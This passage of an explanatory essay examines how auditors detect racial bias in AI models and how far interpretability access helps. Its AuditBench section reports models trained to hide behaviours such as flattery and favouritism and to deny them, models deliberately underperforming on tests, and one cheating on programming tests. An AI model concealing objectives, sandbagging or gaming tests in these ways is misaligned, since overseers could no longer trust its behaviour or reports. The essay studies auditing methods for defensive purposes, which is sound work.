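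The original answers may not be racially biased. If the model took the words as colours, it may only have learned that English associates black with gloom and guilt. Telling it that the words were colours left the pairings almost unchanged, at 93.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is reasonable for a reader who takes offence, but it means a model can produce racial bias without representing race. The fine-tuning result also has a simpler explanation, because the example answers discussed racial disparities and could have taught the model to talk about bias in general.

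The insertion experiment is harder to dismiss. It reduced bias in the output by strengthening the representation of race, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race. The results are compatible, because the effect of an internal signal depends on what later layers do with it. In the hiring task the signal raised a candidate's chances, and in the matching task it seems to have made the model's answers more cautious. An auditor who found a clear representation of race in the bank's model would therefore not know whom it helped or harmed. If she found none, she still couldn't conclude that the model was unbiased, since Model B penalises Black names without one.

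### Comparing auditors with different access

A more direct way to measure the value of internal access is to hide a known fault in a model and see who finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such contests from 2025. In one, run by Samuel Marks and others, three of four teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective. In the other, run by Jordan Taylor and others, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

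People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit the behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each condition it also got one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

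| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to weights or activations. On the models that were easiest to investigate, tools for reading or changing activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. The honesty vector did the most harm because it often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

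None of the 14 behaviours was racial bias. In the closest case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

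Internal access may still be useful. The study measured how well an agent running on one fairly small model used each tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often overlooked good evidence. In one case, an internal tool revealed activity connected with competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. Some output-only tools also require more control than a commercial service may give its customers, such as the ability to choose the first words of the model's answer.

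In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a similar test with simpler models. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and put a single flaw into each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one subgroup, which is the kind of fault a racial audit might look for. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 runs on models with a subgroup flaw.

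The prompt had listed the three kinds of flaw, though, and a script written for the task found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems, and 15 per cent of those that Liu and Yang could check were not in the model.

The researchers who tested Astra say that access to a model's weights added little, but their evidence for this is thin. They gave Astra the weights of only two neural networks, neither of which had a planted flaw, and measured how accurately it could describe the networks' predictions. It scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. They could hardly have tested whether the weights help Astra find flaws, because they had added each flaw to a model's output and not to the network itself, so the weights would not have shown it.

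In all these contests, auditors look for a fault in a model's behaviour, which they can in principle discover from outputs if they think of the right inputs. If an auditor already suspects that the bank's model responds to Black names, a paired test takes less work than examining the model's internals. But whether the model combines names, colleges and dialect into one quantity is a question about its internals, and a high score in AuditBench wouldn't show that an auditor could answer it.

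### Who names the direction

Researchers name a direction in a model's activity after the examples they used to find it. In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim described how a doctor could test a cancer model for the concept of fused glands by collecting about 20 images that contain them. The method rejects the concept if its direction has the same effect on the model as a random one. This filters out directions that don't matter, but a direction that strongly affects the model can still have the wrong name.

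Nejadgholi and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their study of a model that detects abusive comments, they distinguish the concept of sentiment, which people define by examples, from the feature that the model has learned, and they assume that the two are closely aligned. With race, that assumption deserves more suspicion. Suppose the Black names in the auditor's examples also suggest lower status than the white names. The difference between the averages is then roughly

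d = (direction for race) + k × (direction for low status)

where k depends on how much the two sets of names differ in status. Removing d would reduce the model's response to both, and nothing in the calculation would tell the auditor how much of the change was due to race. To separate the two, she would have to solve the same problem of construct validity that she faced with her name test.

Alternatively, researchers can look for influential directions first and name them afterwards. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) does this with image classifiers. Its method breaks activations into recurring parts, then identifies which parts would have to appear or disappear to correct the model's mistakes. It needs the right answers but no labels for gender or any other suspected shortcut.

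They tested the method on a classifier that sorted photographs of celebrities by whether the person was blond. Hair colour was strongly correlated with gender in the training data, so the classifier was expected to use gender as a shortcut. Suppressing the directions that the method found raised accuracy for the group with the most errors by up to 10.4 percentage points. But the directions' average correlation with gender was only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and none exceeded 0.4.

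Vitry and colleagues think the method may have struggled to capture a concept as complex as gender, especially as the data contained few blond men. The classifier may also have relied on narrower features that partly overlap with gender, such as make-up or hair length. A bank's model could likewise rely on a mixture of neighbourhood, schooling and writing style that harms Black applicants without matching any category people use. An auditor who searched only for a direction called "race" might find a weak one and miss the mixture.

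### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete record of a network's weights and activations can support more than one account of how it works. Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a subset of its parts that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. Suppose a version of Model A computes its estimate of race twice, as r₁ and r₂, and lowers the score according to the larger one. A circuit with either estimate alone gives the same scores as the full model. An auditor who switched off only r₁ would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use r₁.

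*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how common such ambiguity is, using networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found more than one in every case. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

More than one procedure could also match the same network's internal activity. For example, a network might output "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. One procedure for this checks whether at least one is true, then checks that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true and the second false, then whether the second is true and the first false. Only the first procedure has a step that determines whether both are true. If the network's activity fits both procedures, there may be no single answer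 to whether it "really" computes that step. Likewise, a network's activity could fit one procedure with a step that estimates race and another without one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same kind of ambiguity in larger networks, the Pythia family of open language models, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also found that the different circuits carried out the same function. If that holds for race, an auditor should be wary of a claim that particular neurons are the model's race circuit. She could be more confident that some internal quantity responds to both names and colleges and affects the decision, since that could be true whichever circuit she picked.

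*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families and tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a problem for racial audits because a name is most likely to change a decision that was already close, so the applications where race matters most may have the least certain internal explanations.

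The result can also depend on whether a researcher switches a neuron off by setting its activity to zero or by replacing it with the activity from another input. In one of the paper's studies, the two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons. Karvonen and Marks had run into a similar problem when they set the race and gender directions to zero and the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. When they moved the same directions to the midpoint instead, the models kept working. If they had tried only the first method, they could have mistaken a broken model for one that depended on race.
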